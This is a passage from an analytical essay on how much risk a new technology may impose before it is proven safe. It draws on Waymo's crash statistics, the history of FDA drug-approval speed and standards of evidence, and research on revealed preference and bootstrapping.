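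Critics can overstate the danger of Waymo's taxis by comparing their crash rate, which counts vehicles, with the human rate per crash. If two cars collide, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. Americans had about 1.9 reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so this comparison makes the taxis look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

The human drivers in the benchmark include drunk people, teenagers and people in old cars. That comparison is fair for pedestrians, who share the street with all of them, but less fair for passengers who would otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober professional driver. No public data compare driverless cars with such drivers. The age of the cars seems to matter little, since a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles found 92 per cent fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers in general, and 90 per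 cent fewer than for people in cars from 2018 to 2021.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the IIHS researchers acknowledged another weakness, that driverless taxis often travel empty and so have fewer people in them to injure. Waymo replied, convincingly, that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which airbags went off fell by as much as crashes with injuries.

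### Too few miles to count deaths

At least three people have died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo. In January 2025, a speeding vehicle hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area that nobody was blaming the Waymo. In Tempe, a motorcyclist died after he ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was turning right and a second driver then hit him and fled, according to Particle News. The third was the Dallas death, which happened after the period that Waymo's figures cover.

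Kalra and Paddock's test requires about 275 million miles without a death. Waymo has now driven nearly that far, but its cars have been in at least two fatal crashes. About 60,000 vehicles a year are in fatal crashes in America, or roughly 1.9 for every 100 million miles, so human drivers would have been in about five over Waymo's distance. A car exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would be in two or fewer about one time in eight, which is too often to rule out luck.

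Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to make a statistical claim about deaths, but its cars have so few crashes with serious injuries that their death rate is probably lower than that of human drivers. Waymo also simulated how its software would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results support the same conclusion, though a company's simulation of its own product is weaker evidence than its road record.

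### Faults that came to light without serious injuries

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, after years of freeway tests. Its cars then drove into closed roadworks more than a dozen times. The company paused freeway rides in May 2026, filed a recall report in June, and gradually resumed the rides from late July.

The repair didn't work. On 5 November three Waymos entered a closed stretch of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety", and the company stopped freeway rides in every state. Waymo said the recent incidents had caused no collisions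 or injuries (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

In earlier disputes, Waymo pointed to its safety record, but the 82 per cent figure compares crashes on ordinary streets. It can't show that the cars are safe on freeways, where a worker in a closed lane may have little protection from a car at full speed.

Waymo's cars have also illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin. The company recalled its software over this in December 2025, but the NTSB is investigating further incidents from January 2026. In one of them, a remote worker in Michigan wrongly answered "No" to a prompt from the car, which then drove past a bus with its stop arms out. Human drivers in five other vehicles also passed the bus that morning.

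In the same month, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its car had slowed to under 6 miles per hour, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The Robot Report pointed out that these claims were hard to check because the company had not released a video.

California responded before anyone died on the freeway, unlike the FAA, which left a helicopter route beside Washington's airport in place through years of close calls. In 2026 the state also adopted rules that require more data from companies and tighten the conditions for a permit, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. But the second round of roadworks incidents shows a risk of software repairs, which is that a faulty one puts the same fault in every car.

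### Is safer than a human driver safe enough?

Positive risk balance means that an automated vehicle causes no more harm overall than comparable human driving. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about thirty years, thinks this condition is necessary but not sufficient. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that every American car becomes driverless and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a marked crosswalk in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. Few people would call that acceptable, even with 30,000 fewer deaths a year.

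In a second hypothetical example, driverless cars become perfectly safe for their passengers but three times as dangerous for pedestrians. About 7,500 American pedestrians died in 2022, so roughly 22,500 would die each year. That would still be far fewer than the 40,000 people who now die on the roads each year, but people who couldn't afford the cars would bear much of the danger.

Koopman therefore wants a car to meet several minimum standards at once. Good results on one can't make up for failing another:

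- no more harm overall than comparable human driving
- defensive driving as good as a competent professional's
- no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users
- no unrepaired defect of the kind that leads to a recall
- obedience to road rules, apart from justified exceptions
- nothing that could cost a human driver their licence
- conformity with the industry's safety standards
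- no increase in the danger of transport as a whole, for instance by drawing people away from buses

Waymo's figures so far show no sign that its cars shift risk to pedestrians, because pedestrian injuries have fallen at least as steeply as injuries in general. But the figures don't separate out children or road workers, the people endangered when the cars break the law around school buses and roadworks. These violations also put people at risk well before they show up in crash statistics, so a company that waited for the injury rate to rise would act only after someone had been hurt.

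Software changes are a harder problem because every update slightly changes how the cars drive, so a good record may not carry over to the next version. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, made the same point to Fortune in November 2026. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of its total, that dividing the record by version would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that it tests each version against set criteria before release. That is reasonable, but it means confidence in the newest version depends mainly on tests that outsiders can't repeat.

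More broadly, the industry replies that critics demand perfection while human drivers keep killing people. Waymo cites the RAND scenarios to support early release and argues that society can have both driverless cars and safer roads. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which was sceptical of RAND's analysis in 2017, now takes a similar view. After the IIHS study, the association's chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, said in a statement that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reported.

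Waymo also considers whether cheap taxis could cause more crashes by increasing traffic, and says total driving would have to grow by more than 80 per cent for that to happen. This understates Waymo's case, because if its cars replaced all human driving and had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile, total driving could grow to more than five times its current level before injury crashes increased. Koopman's concern about buses would remain, since a passenger who switches from a very safe bus to a fairly safe car is at greater risk.

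Koopman is right that a total can hide an injustice, but his rule seems too strict if regulators apply it literally. In his school-zone example, banning the cars would return the country to 40,000 deaths a year. It would be better to make the cars slow down and stop at red lights near schools, which engineers could presumably do. His standards work best as a list of faults a company must repair, with the cars banned from the affected streets if the repair fails, much as California has done with freeways.

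### Did the slower company learn as much?

Waymo's history gives some support to staged release with monitoring. The company has learned from its cars' mistakes around school buses and roadworks, and the cars have not been shown to have caused a death. Tesla released its system to far more people, and drivers kept dying in the kinds of crashes that investigators had already explained.

Waymo's trouble with freeway roadworks also supports Wildavsky's view that some faults appear only in use, since years of tests had not fixed the problem before the cars carried passengers. The discovery did little harm because Waymo had opened freeways in only a few areas and regulators were watching. Tests might find other faults without using public roads. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90 per cent of automated vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour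 beforehand, and ordinary situations are the easiest to reproduce on a test track.

However, the histories of four companies can't show that the method of release made the difference. Tesla sells a system that people have to supervise, while Waymo runs driverless taxis, and the two use different sensors on different roads. Waymo also had a rich parent company that could pay for well over a decade of development. It could study the crashes at Uber and Cruise, so its good record may be partly due to lessons from other companies' mistakes. Uber and Cruise had also started with limited fleets.

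Nobody can rank the companies by crash rate, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, another robotaxi company, but could not tell whether those counts were high or low for the distance driven.

Waymo's slow expansion may also have meant more serious crashes. At its present rate, Waymo prevents about one crash with a serious injury or death for every five million miles it drives, so twice the mileage would have prevented about 55 more. This estimate holds only if the extra cars had been as safe as the ones Waymo released, and in the early years they might not have been.

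## Medicines: measured effects of faster and slower approval

The effects of approving medicines faster or slower are easier to estimate than the number of crashes that twice as many driverless taxis would have prevented over the past decade. The United States changed its drug approval rules on known dates, and other countries approved some of the same drugs sooner, so researchers can compare periods and countries. Trials measure a drug's benefits, and doctors and manufacturers report harm to patients.

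### The law of 1962

Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe deformities in thousands of babies around 1960, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) blocked its sale in America because she thought the manufacturer had not tested it enough. But doctors could still hand it out as an experimental drug without telling patients so. About 20,000 Americans received it, and ten deformed babies were born to women who took it early in pregnancy, according to the political scientist David Seidman, in *Protection or Overprotection in Drug Regulation?*

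In 1962 Congress required manufacturers to prove in controlled studies that a new drug worked, and to get FDA permission and patients' consent before testing it on people. One company submitted 430 pages for a drug in 1958 and about 72,000 for another in 1968.

Sam Peltzman, who later studied car safety, estimated in 1973 what the 1962 law had cost. He reasoned that if exaggerated claims had been fooling doctors before the law, demand for a new drug should have dropped after they had tried it for a few years. Demand hardly dropped, so he concluded that little money had been spent on useless drugs. He estimated that avoiding this waste saved about $100 million a year, while having fewer new drugs and less information about them cost $300–400 million, and weaker competition cost another $50 million.

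These figures don't measure lives lost to delay. Peltzman thought the law had so far neither made drugs much safer nor held back any extraordinary advance. He still suspected that people would be better off accepting more tragedies like thalidomide in return for faster progress, but that part of his study was speculative.

At Senate hearings in 1973, the FDA replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and the number of important ones had stayed about the same. Peltzman had allowed for the earlier decline in his model, and he thought the FDA's list of important drugs was too subjective. The senators' better objection was that sales don't show whether a drug works. As Seidman points out, doctors learn little from their own patients without large controlled experiments, so they could easily go on prescribing a useless drug for more than four years.

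The senators also pressed Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Americans lacked. The pharmacologist William Wardell supplied such evidence by comparing the drugs available in Britain and America from 1962 to 1971. He concluded that America had lost more than it gained from its caution. Some heart patients with asthma could tolerate practolol, one of the British drugs in the dispute, but not the American alternative. Practolol later turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

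The FDA's own practices, as well as the law, caused the delay. FDA staff told Seidman that a single sceptical official had been able to block heart drugs, and the agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972. Congress did not change the standard of proof, but the agency then removed some of these bottlenecks, and by 1974 Wardell said it had improved markedly.

### Deadlines after 1992

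In 1992 drug companies agreed to pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. It now aims to decide within six months on priority drugs and ten months on most others. Approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, attribute about two-thirds of the fall to the new system.

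The economists Philipson and Sun estimate that faster drug review was worth $18–31 billion, while the loss of safety cost at most $5.6–16.6 billion. Even the lowest estimate of the gain is slightly larger than the highest estimate of the cost. But the gain includes companies' profits as well as benefits to patients, whereas the harm from unsafe drugs falls on patients.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA researchers re-examined the question the same year and disputed how robust the result was. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, covered a longer period and again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that those drugs had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They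 suspect that reviewers run short of time for the last steps, such as deciding which warnings the label needs. They also accept that deadlines may do more good than harm overall.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found a similar pattern around dates unrelated to any drug. December accounts for 15 per cent of American approvals, nearly twice the monthly average. Approvals also rise in the week before Thanksgiving, but only in America, and before Lunar New Year in Asian countries, but not in America or Europe. Drugs approved just before these informal deadlines had more reported harms, including deaths, after allowing for the disease, the size of the market and whether the drug had priority.

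Cohen and colleagues roughly estimate that rushed reviews lead to between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They could not observe how many patients the same drugs helped, so they don't claim that rushed approvals do net harm. If the FDA is generally too cautious, a hasty approval might be an improvement. But it would be odd to relax the standard only for drugs that happen to be under review in December. Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals more evenly, or giving some drugs from busy periods another review before final approval.

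These studies are weaker evidence against fast approval than they look, because a review that finishes a week before its deadline is hardly faster than one that finishes a week after it. Any harm probably comes from hurrying the last stage of the review, and an agency with more reviewers could be both quicker and more careful.

### How strong should the evidence be?

A drug trial usually compares patients who take the drug with patients who take a placebo or an existing treatment. A useless drug can look effective by luck, so regulators normally set a standard that gives such a drug only a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. A stricter standard keeps out more useless drugs but also rejects more effective ones.

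Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, propose choosing the standard separately for each disease:

1. Estimate the harm to a patient from a useless drug with side effects, on a scale from 0 for no loss of health to 1 for death. National data on injuries from medical treatment give 0.07.
2. Estimate the harm of going without a good drug from the severity of the disease. This is deaths plus years lived with disability, divided by deaths plus the number of people who have the disease. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71.
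3. Assume an even chance, before the trial, that the drug works.
4. Choose the trial size and the standard that minimise the total expected harm, including harm to people in the trial and to everyone who has to wait for it to finish.

For a trial of a given size, only the harm from wrong decisions depends on the standard. For each pancreatic cancer patient it is:

½ × 0.07 × (chance that a useless drug passes) + ½ × 0.71 × (chance that a good drug fails)

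The best trial for pancreatic cancer has 1,027 patients in each group. The table compares two standards for a trial of that size. In the table, a good drug is one with a fairly small benefit.

| Standard | Useless drug passes | Good drug fails | Expected harm per 1,000 patients, in equivalent deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customary | 2.5% | 19.1% | 69 |
| Best for pancreatic cancer | 27.9% | 1.2% | 14 |

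The lenient standard approves more than a quarter of useless drugs, but it still does much better than the customary standard, because missing a good drug is about ten times as harmful as approving a useless one. For prostate cancer, which scores only 0.05, the best figure is 1.2 per cent, which is stricter than the customary standard. A later version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9–27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

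FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) cites the original paper to argue that the FDA is far too conservative. The customary standard is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases in the paper. But the other five, which include diabetes, breast cancer and chronic lung disease, account for about three-quarters of all the cases.

The results also depend on the assumption that a drug has an even chance of working. About 90 per cent of the drugs that enter human trials never win approval, though many of them fail before the final trial. If only one drug in ten worked, the best standard for pancreatic cancer in a trial of the same size would let through about 8 per cent of useless drugs instead of 28 per cent, which is still more lenient than the customary standard. The model also gives every useless drug the same average side effects, so it is of little use for judging one as harmful as thalidomide.

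### The Covid vaccines

Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Pfizer and BioNTech began their large vaccine trial in late July, and the FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 11 December. A vaccine usually takes many years, partly because companies finish one stage and study the results before paying for the next. In 2020 companies overlapped the stages. They also made doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and would have thrown away the doses of any vaccine that failed. Governments took on much of the financial risk by paying for development or ordering doses in advance.

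Covid vaccines still went through large controlled trials despite their accelerated approval. About 44,000 people took part in Pfizer's trial, and in the main analysis 162 people given a placebo caught Covid, compared with 8 given the vaccine. *Peltzman Revisited*, a working paper by the economist Casey Mulligan, concludes that the accelerated approval had unprecedented net benefits.

Even this trial delayed the vaccine, and well over 100,000 Americans died of Covid between its start and the authorisation, though few doses existed that could have saved them. The trial was also too small to detect very rare side effects. If 20,000 people receive a vaccine and none has a particular side effect, the trial can rule out only risks above about one in 6,700. In April 2021 American officials paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six cases of a rare, dangerous kind of blood clot among nearly seven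 million doses. Only wide use could have revealed a risk that small, which supports Wildavsky's view of trial and error. However, officials found it because they were looking for it, and they acted within weeks.

### Looser rules in 2026

In February 2026 the FDA announced that it would normally ask for one rigorous trial of a new drug instead of two (Neff, *FDA Moves Toward Faster Drug Approvals*, 2026). The two-trial standard dated from the 1960s, but the agency had often made exceptions, such as for rare diseases (Genetic Literacy Project, *FDA’s expedited drug reviews are hailed in some quarters*, 2026).

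If a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing each trial, or one in 40, its chance of passing two is about one in 1,600. By Montazerhodjat and Lo's figures, the old two-trial rule was too strict for all 25 diseases, while the new one-trial rule is slightly too lenient for the five with the strictest standards. The FDA has not adopted their method. In January it issued guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. According to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), the first approach the agency proposes still starts from a fixed chance of approving a useless drug.

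The FDA has also begun to offer some companies vouchers for reviews lasting 30 to 60 days. The evidence on whether very short reviews lead to later safety problems is mixed, although Drug Discovery News' *FDA compresses drug review timelines in new national priority initiative* warns that research consistently links the two. An analysis of 260 treatments reported by AJMC, a medical journal, found that safety actions came much sooner for drugs in two of the FDA's fast programmes. But they also came sooner for drugs whose reviews had taken more than 400 days, and for drugs whose makers had to keep studying them after approval. An early safety action can mean that a drug is more dangerous or that people are watching it more closely.

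Another fast route, accelerated approval, lets the FDA approve drugs for serious conditions based on indirect signs that are reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, as ICER's *Strengthening the FDA’s Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026) explains. Citeline's *Safety Events For Accelerated Approval Drugs Highlighted As Expansion Looms* reports that among drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, those given accelerated approval had more safety problems afterwards. The one-trial rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on patients' lives. Marty Makary, the commissioner who introduced it, had resigned by mid-May, according to AJMC's *5 Key Regulatory Shifts From Makary's Era at the FDA* (2026).

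### From medicines to vehicles

A driverless-car company could copy the vaccine makers by building cars and depots while tests continue, and scrapping them if the tests go badly. Car regulators could also learn from the deadline studies to hire enough reviewers before promising quick decisions.

Randomised trials are harder to copy for driverless cars. Patients in a trial are assigned to treatments at random, so the two groups are alike on average. Waymo has to construct a comparable group of human drivers from police records, and most disputes about its figures concern that comparison. A city could help by allowing driverless taxis only in randomly chosen districts or weeks, but serious crashes are so rare that the trial would have to be very large.

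Doctors also decide which patients get a drug. Wardell wanted them to judge its risks for each patient, and they can refuse to give it to a pregnant woman. Some of the law's defenders thought doctors did this badly, but with driverless cars, nobody decides whether to expose each cyclist to the risk. The company can only keep its cars off certain streets or out of bad weather.

A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, although thalidomide also harmed children whose mothers took it during pregnancy. In Montazerhodjat and Lo's model, the patients who might suffer from an ineffective drug are also the ones who would benefit from an effective one. Volunteers in drug trials agree to the risk, whereas a car can kill pedestrians who have not agreed to it.

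In their model, once a disease has more than about 200,000 patients, adding more makes the best trial larger but hardly changes the standard of proof. By the same reasoning, the large total of road deaths doesn't by itself justify releasing driverless cars on weaker evidence. The standard depends instead on how much worse it is for each person to miss a good treatment than to get a bad one. For someone dying of pancreatic cancer, missing a good treatment is about ten times worse. Few people choosing between a driverless taxi and an ordinary one are in a similar position.

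## Whether past tolerance of a risk makes a new risk acceptable

Volunteers in a drug trial sign a form accepting the risk, but nobody asked the children who played in American streets in the 1920s whether they accepted the risk from cars. When people haven't been asked, some risk analysts have tried to infer what they accept from what they have put up with, a method called revealed preference. If the inference is sound, it could support the last premise of the precedent argument, that developers may now impose the risks people tolerated in the past.

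### Starr's curves

Chauncey Starr had built nuclear reactors before he became dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles. In a 1969 article in the journal *Science*, he tried to work out how much risk Americans accepted in return for a given benefit. He measured risk in deaths per hour of exposure, which let him compare an hour of skiing with an hour of driving. For voluntary activities, he took the benefit to be what the average participant spent on the activity. For involuntary ones, he used roughly what the activity added to a person's yearly income.

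Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote the two assumptions behind this method. National accident records had to be good enough to show consistent patterns, and the preferences they revealed had to last long enough to be useful for prediction. Starr drew three main conclusions:

- People accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.
- The risk they accept rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so an activity worth twice as much can be eight times as dangerous.
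- They seem to use the risk of dying from disease as a yardstick for other risks.

The death rate from disease, which serves as the yardstick, was about one death per million hours of life, since roughly 1 per cent of Americans died each year and a year has 8,760 hours. Driving was slightly less dangerous per hour. Because so many people drove, Starr thought its death rate probably represented "a true societal judgment" about acceptable risk.

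Starr was more careful than many people who cited him. After the geneticist Joshua Lederberg criticised his article in a newspaper column, Starr replied in a letter in January 1970 that he had described the historical balance between benefit and risk and had not tried "to establish or advocate social value criteria". He called the analysis approximate and exploratory, and said that a fuller study would have to include disabilities and other costs as well as deaths.

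Starr also doubted that trial and error was still good enough. In the 1969 article he accepted that society had balanced benefit and harm this way, correcting mistakes as they appeared. But a technology is hard to change once the economy has grown up around it, and he estimated that the time from first use to widespread use had shrunk about tenfold in a century. A technology could therefore be in widespread use before anyone had measured its effects. He wanted people to predict those effects and, where possible, to try new developments in the smallest group that would give a proper test.

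This problem later became known as Collingridge's dilemma. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, at first people know too little about a technology's effects to control it well, and by the time they know enough, groups with an interest in the technology obstruct control. The long fight over airbags is a fair example. Software updates make the dilemma less severe, since a driverless-car company can change its whole fleet in days, but they don't remove the company's interest in keeping the cars on the road.

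### Fitting the curves again

Otway and Cohen worked in Vienna on a joint project of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the research institute IIASA. They admired Starr's work but worried that others were treating his results as laws of behaviour, so they repeated his calculations with the same data.

The cube relation came partly from miners, whose accident rates rose roughly with the cube of their hourly wage. But miners would earn most of that wage in a safe mine too. Otway and Cohen put the basic wage at about $2.00 an hour and counted only the rest as payment for danger. Measured this way, risk rose roughly in proportion to that extra pay. The relation changes so much because a rise from $2.50 to $3.00 adds only 20 per cent to the whole wage but doubles the part above $2.00. An earlier reanalysis they cite added other kinds of mining and figures from several states, and found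 no good reason to infer any relationship.

They then fitted new curves to Starr's data on other activities.

| Data | Risk rises with this power of the benefit | Effect of doubling the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Starr's general rule | 3 | 8 times the risk |
| Miners, counting only pay above $2.00 an hour | about 1 | about twice the risk |
| Voluntary activities | 1.8 | 3.5 times the risk |
| Involuntary activities | about 6 | about 64 times the risk |

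The new curves for voluntary and involuntary activities cross, so the gap between them varies with the level of benefit and is zero at one level. Otway and Cohen therefore called any fixed ratio between the two speculative.

The involuntary curve was especially weak. Its four points were motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so the position of that point was arbitrary. Many people would also call flying voluntary. He valued electricity at about $1,000 a year for each American by estimating how much smaller the economy would be without it. Otway and Cohen used the industry's output instead and estimated only about $100. Neither figure is obviously wrong, but under the cube rule a tenfold difference in benefit means a thousandfold difference in acceptable risk, which is as large as the gap Starr had found between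 voluntary and involuntary activities.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues repeated the analysis in 1979 for 25 activities and technologies, using yearly deaths to measure risk and consumer spending to measure benefit. They found at most a weak relationship between risk and benefit, and no clear double standard for voluntary and involuntary risks.

Later history also counts against the idea that Americans had settled on an acceptable level of danger on the road. Congress passed the 1966 safety law three years before Starr's article, and deaths per mile have since fallen by 78 per cent. People who were content with the old risk would probably not have paid so much to reduce it. Starr also noticed that more people drove as driving became safer, but Otway and Cohen pointed out that incomes grew about fourfold while car travel grew about sevenfold, so many of the new drivers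 may have started driving because they could now afford a car.

### What people say when asked

Researchers can also ask people directly which risks they find acceptable. In 1978 Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues published a survey of 76 people, all members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon or their spouses. Each person judged either the risks or the benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns. Everyone then said whether each risk was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be, and by how much.

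Only 40 per cent of the answers were "acceptable", and half were "too risky". If existing risks showed what people accept, most answers would have been "acceptable". However, people tended to allow more risk where they saw more benefit, so Starr's idea described how people thought risks should be arranged somewhat better than it described how society had arranged them.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the survey online with 75 Americans recruited in August 2013.

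| | 1978 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Too risky | 50% | 25.8% |
| Acceptable as it is | 40% | 66.4% |
| Could be riskier | 10% | 7.7% |
| Correlation between benefit and acceptable risk | 0.31 and 0.42 | −0.12 and −0.19 |

Each correlation appears twice because people who thought about benefits first gave slightly different answers from people who thought about risks first. The 2013 correlations are too weak to distinguish from zero, so the replication did not reproduce even the limited support for Starr's idea.

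People may have called more risks acceptable in 2013 because many of the activities had become safer. The samples also differed, since the 1978 group was liberal and unusually concerned about the environment. Fox-Glassman and Weber warn against precise comparisons because both surveys had so few people.

In their results, people thought airliners could acceptably be somewhat riskier than they were, although only nuclear power ranked higher on a scale of dread. They thought driving would have to become about five to eight times safer to be acceptable. Americans had lived with cars for more than a century without coming to regard the danger as acceptable, and they seem to have become content with airliners only after flying became extremely safe.

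The exact multiples aren't very reliable. The same people wanted skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer but handguns hardly safer, though they rated handguns the most dangerous item on the list. The survey is better evidence about what makes a risk seem large. In 2013, as in 1978, ratings fell along two main dimensions: how much people dreaded a risk, and how new and poorly understood it seemed. By 2013, the dread dimension also included how involuntary and hard to control a risk seemed. Starr was probably right that people care whether they choose a risk, even though his factor of 1,000 had little basis.

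### How safe people want driverless cars to be

For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, for either human-driven or driverless cars. They reported that people found the two equally tolerable only if driverless cars were four to five times as safe. Half of the respondents wanted a risk about 100 times lower than the existing one before they would accept it more fully.

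If Waymo's comparison with human drivers is fair, its cars already meet the lower standard for injuries. An 82 per cent reduction makes them about 5.6 times as safe per mile. The higher standard would require a 99 per cent reduction. If every car met it, American road deaths would fall from about 39,000 a year to fewer than 400. The release policy in RAND's model, which allows cars that are only 10 per cent safer than human drivers, would meet neither standard.

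Drivers make these demands partly because they are confident in their own driving. In Michael Nees's 2019 survey of American drivers, most thought they drove more safely than average, and most wanted a driverless car to be safer than their own driving before they would ride in one, buy one or allow it on public roads. In three experiments with 4,566 people, published in 2021, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan found that people demanded extremely high levels of safety because they thought they drove more safely than average and generally distrusted algorithms. The researchers had little success in changing these attitudes.

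Although most drivers can't be much better than the typical one, wanting a self-driving car to be safer than the average driver is less irrational than it sounds. That average includes drunk people and teenagers, so a sober, experienced driver would be in more danger after switching to a car that was only as safe as average.

People can refuse to ride in a driverless car for any reason, but banning the cars from public roads affects everyone else who uses those roads, so a ban needs a better reason than people's overconfidence in their own driving. A company can use surveys to estimate how many customers it will get, and a regulator can use them to estimate how much opposition to expect. Surveys are weaker evidence of what a regulator ought to allow, especially if respondents haven't considered how many people would die while the cars were being improved.

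### The case against bootstrapping

In risk analysis, bootstrapping means using the levels of risk that people tolerated in the past as the standard for new risks. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, compared bootstrapping with leaving decisions to experts and with formal methods such as cost-benefit analysis.

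One objection to bootstrapping, which judges new risks by the risks society has already tolerated, is that it treats whatever society put up with as right. People may have tolerated a risk because they didn't know about it, couldn't afford to avoid it or had no political power. For example, after Cincinnati's voters rejected a limit on the speed of cars in the 1920s, an analyst could have said that the city had accepted fast cars, but the children most likely to be hit had no vote.

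Bootstrapping also leaves out the alternatives people had. Fischhoff and colleagues point out that a decision about acceptable risk is a choice between options, so there can be no "single all-purpose number" for a whole society. In 1950 most Americans could choose between driving without a seat belt and not driving. Their decision to drive doesn't show that they would have refused a belt, or that selling an equally dangerous car is acceptable now that safer ones exist.

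The answer depends heavily on which precedent one chooses, so a company that could choose its own could justify a very high risk. The American road death rate per mile was almost 18 times as high in 1923 as in 2024, and the estimated rate for flying in 1912 was more than 900 times the 2024 road rate.

Death records can also hide what people did to avoid a danger. *Risky Business*, a British essay on risk, points out that about a third as many children died on Britain's roads in the late 1990s as in 1922, when there was hardly any traffic and the speed limit was 20 miles per hour. It attributes the fall to parents no longer letting their children out because they thought the streets were too dangerous. Better medical care must have helped too. But if the essay's explanation is even partly right, an analyst would be wrong to take the low death toll as a sign that parents accepted the traffic,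 since deaths fell partly because they did not.

A serious defence of bootstrapping is that, over decades, people discover consequences of a technology that no committee would have predicted, and they adjust laws, prices and habits in response. The resulting balance may reflect things that an analyst would miss in a few months of study. Otway and Cohen granted that revealed preferences come from real decisions rather than the artificial setting of a laboratory.

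Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse gave some support to this view in their 1986 book *Averting Catastrophe*. According to *And Grappling With Its Risks*, a review in The Scientist, they began by believing that the United States had botched the regulation of risky technologies. After studying toxic chemicals, nuclear reactors, genetic engineering, ozone depletion and the greenhouse effect, they concluded that the process had been "surprisingly intelligent". But the process they admired included precautions as well as experience. Genetic engineers, for example, began with strict containment in the 1970s and relaxed it as experiments showed less danger than they had feared.

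The other methods are not reliable either. Fischhoff and colleagues thought every method favoured some interests over others, which made the choice of method political. The FAA's formal analysis forecasting the 737 MAX's risk depended on a guess about how pilots would react. Past experience is therefore worth consulting, particularly as a warning. If a new product would be much more dangerous than things people have already rejected, its maker needs a strong justification. If people once tolerated something equally dangerous, that is much weaker evidence that they should accept the new product.

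### Comparing the wrong risks

In *Fallacies of Risk* (2004), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson described what he called the sheer size fallacy, the argument that people who accept one risk should also accept another because it is smaller. This is a mistake because the second risk usually adds to the first. The fact that ten people a year die on a town's roads is no reason for the town to accept a factory that would kill five more.

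Comparing two risks makes sense when they are alternatives in the same decision, as when a city decides whether people will travel in driverless taxis or drive themselves. The delay argument can therefore avoid the fallacy, but the precedent argument commits the fallacy if it compares a driverless taxi with the cars of 1923, because nobody now has to choose between them.

Hansson also criticised errors that favour caution. One is to conclude that we should not decide now because we will know more later. Waiting is also a decision, and people may be dying in the meantime. Another error is to assume that scientists should decide whether a risk is acceptable because they can measure it. An engineer can estimate how many people a car will kill, but that gives the engineer no special authority to decide who should bear the danger.

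In a separate 2003 paper, Hansson proposed that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Two drivers endanger each other, but each gains from being allowed to drive. A child in 1923 whose family had no car faced the danger and got much less in return, perhaps cheaper deliveries or a faster ambulance. Many of the people killed on the roads in those early years had been exposed to a risk that would fail Hansson's test, even if cars eventually made most people better off.

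### Winners, losers and compensation

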